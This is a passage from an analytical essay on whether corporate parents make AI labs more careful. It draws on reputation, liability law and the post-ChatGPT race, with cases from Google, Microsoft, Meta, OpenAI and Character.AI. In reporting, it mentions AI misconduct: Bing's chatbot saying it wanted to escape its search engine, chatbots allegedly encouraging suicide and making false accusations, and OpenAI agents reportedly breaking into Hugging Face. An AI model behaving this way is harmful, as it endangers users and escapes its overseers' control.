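- avoiding unjust treatment of groups of people, which covers slurs, stereotypes and claims that one group is inferior to another;
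- avoiding misinformation, which also covers "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement" and support for or opposition to a political candidate.

Some of these rules address serious danger to individuals, such as the one forbidding instructions for violent assault or human trafficking. Others mostly protect the company, because a chatbot whose answers favor one candidate is a bigger problem for Google than for the person talking to it. Fortune (2022) reported that Lemoine, besides his claims about sentience, said LaMDA was biased against people of some races and religions.

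No rule mentions pathogens, attacks on infrastructure or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Thoppilan and colleagues do discuss people using the technology to impersonate others and spread misinformation, but they leave malicious use and the manipulation of users mainly to future research. LaMDA made up facts about a mountain and could not have helped anyone build a weapon, so Google never had to decide whether to release a dangerous model, and these gaps aren't evidence that it was careless about catastrophic harm. Its decision concerned embarrassing output, with some risk to individual users.

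### Tay, BlenderBot and Galactica

While the Meena team was still working in secret, some Google employees worried about an embarrassment like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users goaded Tay into praising Hitler and calling for a race war, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. MIT Technology Review's article on Meena and Gizmodo's report on the staff meeting both brought up Tay as a reason for holding back.

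Tay shows how quickly a chatbot can embarrass a large company, but it doesn't show that the embarrassment does lasting damage to the core business. Microsoft sold software mainly to other companies, and Tay was an experiment on another company's website. Seven years later, despite having been through the Tay scandal, Microsoft was ready to put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine ahead of Google.

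Meta fits less easily with the view that corporate parents hold back chatbots, because it released two AI tools in the months before ChatGPT. It released BlenderBot in August 2022, and defended it and left it up after it made racist comments. It released Galactica in November, but withdrew it after three days when critics objected that its summaries of scientific research were inaccurate and sometimes biased. Meta did worry about bad publicity. Employees had to answer questions about how outsiders might misinterpret a project before they could launch it, and public relations staff reviewed some projects, according to a person familiar with the process who spoke to the Post. But that review didn't prevent either release.

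Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", and he blamed its cool reception on Meta being "overly careful about content moderation". If a user asked about religion, for example, BlenderBot would change the subject. LeCun had an obvious interest in explaining why a rival's chatbot had succeeded where his employer's had failed. But if he is right, a parent's caution can lower G as well as respond to it, because the company removes whatever might offend, users lose interest, and the next release looks even less worth the risk.

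Galactica and ChatGPT appeared in the same month, and both stated false things confidently. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, while ChatGPT became a sensation. This could be because people hold famous companies to a higher standard, but Galactica was also meant for summarizing research, where an invented fact matters more than in a joke or a poem.

### Independent labs that also held back

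A lab without a corporate parent may also withhold a model. OpenAI, which had no search engine to protect, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version to the public. It said that people could use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in huge quantities. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Google was more cautious, though, since its leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena.

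Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It did not want to speed up progress in AI and aimed to be careful about demonstrating the most advanced abilities. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

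These labs gave different reasons from Google's. OpenAI worried about how people would use GPT-2, and Anthropic about how a release would affect the pace of the whole field. Pichai and Dean worried about how a chatbot would affect Google. Stated reasons are easy to give, and a reputation for responsibility helped two young labs that needed to attract researchers and donors or investors. Neither lab had much revenue to lose by waiting. Still, their founders' beliefs seem to have been at least part of why they held back, as the parent's reputation was at Google.

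Rivals also influenced when Google and Anthropic released their chatbots. Each company had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out but offered one to the public only afterwards. For Anthropic, a rival's release made its own release seem less harmful, while for Google it made waiting seem more expensive. An outsider looking only at the dates would have trouble telling these motives apart.

### What restaurants show about shared names

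There are few AI cases, so it helps to look at an industry with thousands of firms. Restaurant chains resemble corporate parents in that a scandal at one branch can drive customers away from the others. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied whether this makes branches cleaner.

Jin and Leslie used health inspections of restaurants in Los Angeles County from the second half of the 1990s. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, but until January 1998 restaurants didn't have to display the result, so customers had little besides experience and the restaurant's name to judge it by. The county then introduced window cards showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Jin and Leslie could compare chain restaurants with independent ones when reputation was the main incentive, and then see what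 changed once customers could read the grade.

Jin and Leslie found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants an incentive to be clean. The effect was weaker at franchised branches, where a local owner runs the restaurant under the chain's name, and they concluded that these branches tend to free-ride on the chain's reputation. In a chain of 100 branches, for example, one case of food poisoning might cost every branch $1,000 in lost sales. If the company owns them all, it loses $100,000. A franchisee who owns only the branch at fault loses $1,000, and the other owners lose the remaining $99,000. But the franchisee pays the whole cost of a cleaner kitchen, and so will tend to do less cleaning.

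Restaurants also had a stronger reputational incentive to keep clean in areas where they depended more on repeat customers, and this was true of independent restaurants as well as chains. Even so, hygiene improved significantly once the grade cards appeared, so reputation alone had left much room for improvement.

An AI lab inside a large company can be in the franchisee's position. De Freitas and Shazeer stood to gain a lot from a successful chatbot, while most of the damage from a bad one would have fallen on search. But the decision belonged to executives responsible for all of Google, and they refused to release it. The two researchers then left, and Character.AI released its chatbot in 2022, before Google was willing to release LaMDA to the general public. This is at best a rough experiment, in which the same people worked on similar technology with and without the Google name at risk.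 They left because they wanted to release a chatbot, and by 2022 they had also had another year to improve the technology, so the Google name was not the only difference.

The comparison with restaurants works best for harms that are frequent and easy to trace, and is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Diners who fall ill can often guess which restaurant was responsible, and they can eat somewhere else next week. Similarly, people who see a screenshot of a racist chatbot know which company it belongs to.

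The LaMDA case therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a parent with a valuable name can hold back a chatbot that might embarrass it, as long as it has little to gain from releasing it. The case can't show how much extra caution the parent caused, because nobody knows when an independent lab with the same model in 2020 would have released it. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until late 2022, so an independent lab might have released the model only a little earlier than Google did. The case also isn't much of a guide to dangerous models, since a dangerous model that is polite and accurate might pass every test that a company worried about its brand would think to run.

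## Liability: whether a parent's wealth makes its lab more careful

A parent's wealth could make its lab more careful about any harm that leads to a lawsuit, but only if a court can make the parent pay and the damages are more than the lab could pay alone.

### When a parent pays for its lab's harm

When the lab is a division, a court can reach the parent's money directly. Google, for example, offers its chatbot Gemini under its own name, so an injured user can sue Google. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, but that protects little of Alphabet's wealth, because nearly all of Alphabet's business is inside Google.

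When the lab is a separate subsidiary, the parent normally risks only what it has invested in the lab. Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, describe two exceptions in American environmental law. A court may treat the subsidiary's debts as the parent's, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Courts seldom do this, and they usually want evidence that the parent misused the subsidiary, for example to commit fraud. A parent is also liable for its own actions if it took part in the harmful conduct.

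The leading case on a parent's liability for taking part in its subsidiary's operations is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The government wanted the food company Bestfoods to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. The Court ruled that controlling a subsidiary does not by itself make the parent liable. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, from the law firm that argued the case for Bestfoods, explains that the parent must have helped to run the polluting plant. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts partly because one man who worked only for the parent had been heavily involved in dealing with the plant's pollution.

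This might lead a parent that worried only about lawsuits to supervise a separate AI lab less. The parent stays legally safe if it only sets the lab's budget and chooses its directors, but if it sends its own safety staff to decide which models the lab may release, it could become liable for the staff's mistakes.

*Bestfoods* interprets a single pollution law, however, and courts hearing AI cases mostly apply state law on negligence and defective products. Under state law, a parent that puts its lab's model into its own products can be sued as the seller, whichever company trained the model. Keeping the lab in a separate subsidiary protects the parent best when the lab sells its models itself.

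### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made it easier than others to hold parents liable. The ruling therefore gave parents more protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses this difference to study how a parent's liability affects pollution.

They compared the change in toxic emissions at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection with the change at other subsidiaries, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if emissions rose by 10% in the first group and 3% in the second, they would attribute 7 percentage points to the ruling. This removes the effect of anything that changed emissions equally in both groups, such as a recession. It gives the wrong answer if emissions in the two groups were already changing at different rates before the ruling.

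Akey and Appel found that stronger liability protection for parents led to a 5–9% increase in their subsidiaries' toxic emissions. Production didn't rise, but the subsidiaries seem to have invested less in technology that reduces pollution. In slides on the study, they add that the less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase. The judgment-proof problem predicts this, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own cleanup has the same reason to be careful whether or not its parent is liable.

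This is good evidence that a parent's liability affects how much a subsidiary spends on preventing harm, and testing and safeguards are a reasonable AI equivalent of pollution control. The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI. Chemical plants release pollution routinely, under a law that makes companies pay for the clean-up, but nobody yet knows how much courts will make companies pay for harm caused by AI. Most parent-owned AI labs are also divisions rather than subsidiaries, so their parents have no such protection to gain. The effect was also modest. A plant that would have emitted 100 tonnes emitted 105 to 109, so plants kept most of their pollution control after the change.

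*New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, with each additional layer of companies in a corporate group associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. But this is only a correlation, and a company with unusually dirty plants has good reason to put more layers between them and its head office.

### Moving dangerous work into small companies

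A large company can also avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for hazards that make workers ill years after exposure. If a manufacturer hands a dangerous step to a small supplier, the supplier may have paid out its profits and closed by the time its workers fall ill, leaving them with nobody to sue who can pay.

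To test whether companies did this, Ringleb and Wiggins compared how many small companies entered industries with different levels of hazard as liability increased in the early 1970s, and found that more entered the riskier ones. They estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small companies in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found that firms facing claims from workers exposed to hazardous materials were less likely to keep successive stages of production in-house.

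The number of new companies doesn't show why people founded them, though. Higher liability raises existing firms' costs, which can make room for newcomers who intend to pay their debts. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* also reports more mixed results. It compared American states' pollution laws over time and found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, once the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution also influences which laws states adopt. Small firms may have specialized in riskier work, but their number had not necessarily grown.

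An AI company can't easily copy the manufacturer in this example, because training a leading model costs far more than a small supplier could afford. But it can leave the riskiest uses of a model to start-ups with few assets to lose. The chatbot cases that have reached court so far also lack the long delay that Ringleb and Wiggins describe, since families have often sued within months of a death.

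### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI is the closest thing to a test of how the same people behave under different owners. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built the chatbot that Google would not release. In 2022, their start-up released a companion chatbot that plays a character and can talk with a user for months.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who used Character.AI, killed himself in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its two founders, but did not buy the company. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October.

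Google denied responsibility for an app that another company had built and run. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including claims against Google. Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's account was true, and on that basis she accepted that Google could be liable for supplying part of the product and for knowingly helping Character.AI. Google therefore could not leave the case just by pointing out that Character.AI was a separate company. Garcia's claims concerned what Google itself had done, so she did not need the court to pierce any corporate veil.

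The case never went to trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 announced that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, which families had filed in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether Google paid anything, or how much.

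Google refused to release the chatbot, and a start-up with far less to lose released one. This may be evidence that parents restrain their labs, but it is only weak evidence that a parent's exposure to lawsuits was the reason, because Google seems to have worried mainly about its reputation.

The history also looks like a way to avoid the restraint that liability imposes. Google ended up with the researchers and a licence to the technology, while Character.AI kept the app and had to defend it in court. This resembles the divestment that Ringleb and Wiggins describe, except that Google doesn't appear to have planned it. Sundar Pichai had asked the two men to stay at Google, and Setzer died six months before the licensing deal. Google may have chosen a licence over a purchase to avoid taking on Character.AI's debts, but it may also have wanted to avoid competition regulators' scrutiny of mergers.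 The licence did not keep Google out of court.

Shazeer then helped to lead the work on Gemini, and families later sued Google over that chatbot too. Google was at least as rich when he returned from the start-up as when he first worked on chatbots there, yet by then it was offering one to the public, so its wealth can't explain the change. Better technology and the success of ChatGPT may each explain some of it.

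### Suits against OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has no corporate parent, and it faces the best-known chatbot suit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. His parents sued that August. Besides negligence, they claim strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

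On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered Raine's case and similar ones to proceed together, so that one judge can handle the evidence and legal questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding.

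The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, filed the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini on 4 March 2026. Gavalas died in October 2025 after about two months of conversations in which, his family says, the chatbot acted as his wife, sent him on violent missions and encouraged his suicide. The family sued both Google and Alphabet, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that AI models are not perfect.

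In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the court papers, also sued Google. They say Gemini, which she used on a school-issued laptop, helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt. Google said it had added the crisis-hotline information long shown in its search engine to its AI search features, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

| Case | Defendants | Filed | Alleged harm | Position in late November 2026 |
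|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Character.AI, its founders and Google | October 2024 | Suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine | OpenAI and Sam Altman | August 2025 | Suicide | Pending with similar cases |
| Soelberg estate | OpenAI, Altman and others | December 2025 | Murder and suicide | Pending; the judge refused to dismiss it in April |
| Starbuck | Google | October 2025 | False accusations | Pending; the judge refused to dismiss it in July |
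| Gavalas | Google and Alphabet | March 2026 | Suicide | Pending |
| Emma | Google | November 2026 | Help in planning a suicide | Pending in federal court |

Neither refusal to dismiss decided whether the company was liable. In the Soelberg case, OpenAI objected that the family was running two suits over the same events, but the judge found them different enough for both to continue (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, is suing Google for defamation because its AI falsely accused him of rape and other crimes. The Delaware court asked only whether his claims were conceivable, a lower standard than federal courts use, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). His evidence that the accusations spread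 widely includes a statement by the same AI that it had given them to 2,843,917 users.

OpenAI faces many more suits than Google does. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reported 30 new ones on a single day in September. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued in October, after Florida had done so in June. The difference is weak evidence that having a parent has made Google more careful, because the number of suits also depends on how many people use a chatbot, what they use it for, and which company lawyers choose to sue first. The rate of serious harm per user would be better evidence.

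The accusations are similar. The attorneys general say that OpenAI hurried from one model to the next with too little safety testing. EdTech Law Center, one of the firms representing Emma, says on its page *Emma v. Google* (2026) that Google's executives knew the Gemini model of December 2025 was their most dangerous yet and rushed it out to gain on competitors. No court has tested either claim. If both are true, having a parent did not prevent the conduct that liability is supposed to discourage.

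These suits are also a poor test of whether wealth matters, because both companies are wealthy enough to pay. A $50 million jury award for a death would equal about an hour and a half of Alphabet's 2022 revenue and about eleven hours of what Microsoft now receives from OpenAI. Each company would pay in full, so the expected cost of such a death is the same for both. A parent's wealth makes a difference for a lab as small as Character.AI, or for a harm so large that even OpenAI couldn't pay for it. No AI company has yet had to pay for a harm of that size.

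### Whether liability works soon enough

By late November 2026, nineteen months after Adam Raine's death, no court had decided whether OpenAI was responsible for it. AI companies replace their models faster than courts decide cases. Google had released a newer Gemini model before Gavalas's family sued over the old one.

Older industries suggest that the wait can be much longer. Hiller studied the litigation over Johns-Manville, a company whose asbestos made people ill. Such illnesses appear late, affect only some of the people exposed and may have other causes, and the company postponed liability and sometimes escaped it. Although wealth therefore helps defendants delay, Hiller points out that a powerful company at least has the potential to pay its victims.

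Companies also dispute whether the law covers chatbots at all. Families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI, which argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their suits, OpenAI asked the court again in November to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts agree that ChatGPT isn't a product, plaintiffs will lose their strict product liability claims and will mostly have to prove carelessness, so the threat of lawsuits will do less to deter labs from releasing a dangerous model.

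The usual reply is that liability changes behavior long before a verdict, because investors, managers, insurers and company lawyers all try to anticipate it. There is fairly good evidence that investors do. In an early draft of their study, Akey and Appel (2018) found that the *Bestfoods* decision was associated with a rise of over 1% in the share prices of the parents most exposed to the change, after allowing for movements in the wider market. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be over $10 billion. But the ruling these investors welcomed went on to increase pollution. They cared about what the company would have to pay, which can be much less than the harm.

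Managers may also prepare for liability without making anything safer. In *Growing Out of Trouble*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) studied companies whose workers had handled a chemical that scientists later identified as a cause of cancer. These companies tended to respond by buying large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash. The purchases made them better able to survive the claims but did nothing for the workers already exposed, and a company's share price typically fell when it announced one.

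Insurers can demand precautions in return for cover, or refuse to cover AI at all. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) appeared beside a headline about growing interest in AI exclusions, clauses that remove AI risks from a policy. An exclusion gives a wealthy parent more reason to be careful, since it must pay for the harm itself. It has less effect on a start-up that could not have paid anyway. Insurers have little power over the largest parents, because a company with hundreds of billions of dollars can do without insurance.

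There is some evidence that companies change their products before they lose in court. Character.AI, a small company without a parent, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, two months before it settled with Garcia. The lawsuits were not the only possible cause of this expensive change, because regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company.

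State governments can also sue over conduct that no individual victim could easily trace to an injury. In the October suits against OpenAI, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The states cite OpenAI's own admissions about a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such claims succeed, courts could penalize a lab for a near miss before a catastrophe happens, though the penalty might be far smaller than the harm it was meant to prevent.

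The threat of liability makes a company safer only if safety is the cheapest way to reduce what it expects to pay. The pollution studies suggest that moving the risk into another company is sometimes cheaper. A parent has less opportunity to do that if its lab is a division and its own name is on the product, so the threat of lawsuits should affect it more than a parent that keeps its lab, or its riskiest products, in a separate company.

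## Competition: what parent companies did after ChatGPT

Google opened a chatbot to the public in March 2023, though it was as rich, as famous and as easy to sue as it had been a year earlier. The most obvious change was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though the technology may also have improved. In the release inequality, q (the added chance of losing the core business by waiting) was no longer close to zero. Microsoft and Meta also sped up, even though chatbots threatened their core businesses much less, so fear of losing the core business can't be the whole explanation.

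### The code red and the Green Lane

Within nine days of ChatGPT's release, Sundar Pichai changed Google's plans and decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). He turned to Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of Google's products, to give up their usual caution.

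In the same month, Pichai and Jeff Dean told employees that Google had to move "conservatively" to protect its reputation. Their remarks are good evidence of why Google had held back, but not a full account of what it was about to do.

Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the council's meeting and described it to her staff. She recalled Walker telling the executives that AI was the company's priority and asking, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. This account comes from a recording that New York Times reporters heard. Communications Today reprinted their article as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

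Inside Google, the emergency became known as a "code red". One executive called the effort "make or break" for the company, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022). Google told its research and trust and safety teams to focus on new prototypes and products for a conference in May. It also considered lowering its safety standards for early prototypes offered to small numbers of users, with a warning that the prototypes might produce false or offensive statements (SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022)).

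By January 2023, an internal Google presentation listed more than 20 products for that year, plus a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features. Google set a stricter standard for search, where it had the most to lose, than for the other products. Deccan Herald, reprinting another New York Times article, reports that the priorities for the search demonstration were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation, while for other products Google would try to reduce, rather than prevent, hateful, dangerous and false output, for example by blocking certain words.

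The presentation also proposed a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, according to Fast Company Middle East. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

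These changes differ in how much safety they give up. A faster review may lose nothing if products used to spend most of the review period waiting in a queue. A review by the team that built the product is weaker, because the reviewers want it released. Recalibrating means Google could release a product it would once have held back, even if the review was the same and everyone agreed on how dangerous the product was. The inequality predicts this last change, since a parent whose core business is threatened accepts a higher chance of harm.

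### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In a Google advertisement, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Gil Luria, an analyst they interviewed, blamed the mistake on Google's rush to catch up.

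Google could have caught the error with an ordinary fact-check before publishing the advertisement. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with outside testers. At a staff meeting in March, an employee called the demonstration "demoralizing", and another said that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, replied that Google had not launched it yet and was still testing it (Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*).

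Those tests produced serious objections. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba advice could kill someone. In February, an employee posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

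Google scored products for readiness in several categories. Gennai told the responsible innovation group in December that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might need only "80, 85 percent, or something" instead of 99%. Nobody outside the company can say how much harm the lower fairness threshold allowed, because the scoring method isn't public.

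In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis and added risks to it, then passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited release.

The accounts conflict over whether Gennai softened the report, but she also said that reviewers weren't supposed to recommend for or against release, because Bard was an "experiment". That restriction may matter more than any change in wording. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of an experiment, so a label meant to protect Google's reputation also took away the reviewers' say in the release. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

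Other evidence that Google weakened its ethics work is less convincing. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in January, including its head of governance, but Google and Alphabet were cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google Cloud's reviews and those in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children's products, but they didn't say that reviews had been compulsory before ChatGPT. The workers Bloomberg interviewed said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them, which is more telling.

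### Gemini's images and AI Overviews

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 and was soon embarrassed again when its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Critics accused it of being "woke". Google admitted it had "missed the mark", as Goldman recounts, and in February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

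Google said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The failure therefore came partly from a safeguard against bias. Google had good reason to want one, since in 2015 its Photos service had labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". The public record doesn't show whether Google's testers missed the problem with historical pictures or found it without getting it fixed, or whether a hurried review was to blame.

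In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, answers written by Gemini, above ordinary search results for all users in the United States. The system told some users to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Google had set its stricter standard for this product the year before, making factual accuracy a priority, so either the standard had slipped or Google's testing wasn't good enough to enforce it.

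Google had kept one important check, having offered similar summaries since 2023 as an opt-in experiment. But a small trial can miss rare mistakes. Suppose one answer in a million is absurd. Ten thousand testers who each make ten searches a day would see an absurd answer about once every ten days, while 100 million people searching at the same rate would see 1,000 a day and post the funniest ones online. A parent with billions of users can therefore embarrass itself with a product that seemed fine in testing.

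### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft began to hurry before ChatGPT was released. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Ethicists and other employees had already warned in internal documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft went ahead and in February 2023 gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in Bing.

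OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing to release a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Soon after the launch, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023).

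Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns because the strange behavior tended to appear in long ones. It could have set such a limit from the beginning. Users in India had complained of similar problems in November 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. It isn't clear whether the people who approved the February launch knew about those complaints.

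In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". Frank Shaw, its head of communications, told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved. But in April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. Microsoft had reportedly gone ahead against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 there, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

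That confirmation settles which model Microsoft used, but not whether Microsoft bypassed the board. Microsoft has said that the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review models before their first release, and that they followed those procedures for GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 only after some people in India had used it. If the New Yorker is right, this is the clearest case here of a company skipping a safety check, and it happened before ChatGPT put any pressure on Microsoft.

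Microsoft also reduced the staff who advised its product teams. In October 2022 it moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained worked with the Bing team, and after the launch they recorded concerns that users might come to depend on the chatbot or mistake it for a person. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023.

Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's rules. Its head, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing. But five current and former employees said Microsoft did not enforce its guidelines consistently. If so, losing the people who helped teams apply them would matter more.

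Microsoft and OpenAI are useful to compare because they were releasing much the same technology. Microsoft, which had a famous name and other businesses, was less cautious with GPT-4. It launched a version in Bing five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March. But OpenAI may not have been thinking only of safety, since Bing's chatbot would compete with ChatGPT. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT less than three months before Microsoft's launch.

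### Meta and the slower companies

The evidence about Meta is thinner. In January 2023, its employees were sharing memos that urged the company to speed up its AI approval process, according to one employee. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always tried to keep its reviews efficient but prioritized making the right decisions. The memos show that some staff wanted faster approvals, but not that managers agreed or that Meta dropped any particular check.

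Meta gave up one safeguard, however, by releasing models that outsiders could download and run themselves. It hoped this would stop rivals from controlling AI as Apple and Google controlled smartphones, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world*. Microsoft could impose a five-turn limit on Bing's chatbot overnight, and Google could switch off Gemini's pictures of people. Meta can't restrict a copy on someone else's computer in this way, so it has more need to find problems before release.

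Axios also described Apple as the big company most visibly behind in AI a year after ChatGPT, and said that Amazon had not yet had much impact with consumer chatbots. Apple earned most of its money from devices, which a chatbot did not obviously threaten. This fits the idea that a parent company hurries when its core business is in danger, although Apple may have had less to release.

| Product | Check that the company shortened, overrode or failed to apply | Check that it kept or added |
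|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | Reviewers' advice to block release; the threshold for fairness | The threshold for child safety; release to some users first |
| Gemini's images | Testing missed or did not fix errors in historical pictures | Google stopped pictures of people after release |
| AI Overviews | The strict standard of accuracy for search did not hold | A long voluntary trial before the wider release |
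| GPT-4 test in India | Clearance by the joint safety board, reportedly | None that Microsoft has described |
| Bing chatbot | OpenAI's warning; internal guidelines, according to some employees | Release to a limited group; a five-turn limit after the launch |
| Meta's AI products | None confirmed, though staff asked for faster approval | Reviews before release |

### Why delay became expensive

Google's search business brought in $149 billion a year, so even a small threat to it could outweigh a scandal. An extra two-percentage-point chance of losing search altogether would mean an expected loss of about $3 billion a year, slightly more than a scandal certain to drive away 1% of Alphabet's revenue. Timnit Gebru, a former Google ethics researcher, suggested in January 2023 that Google might now see chatbots as a threat to its main business and decide that the risk was worth taking.

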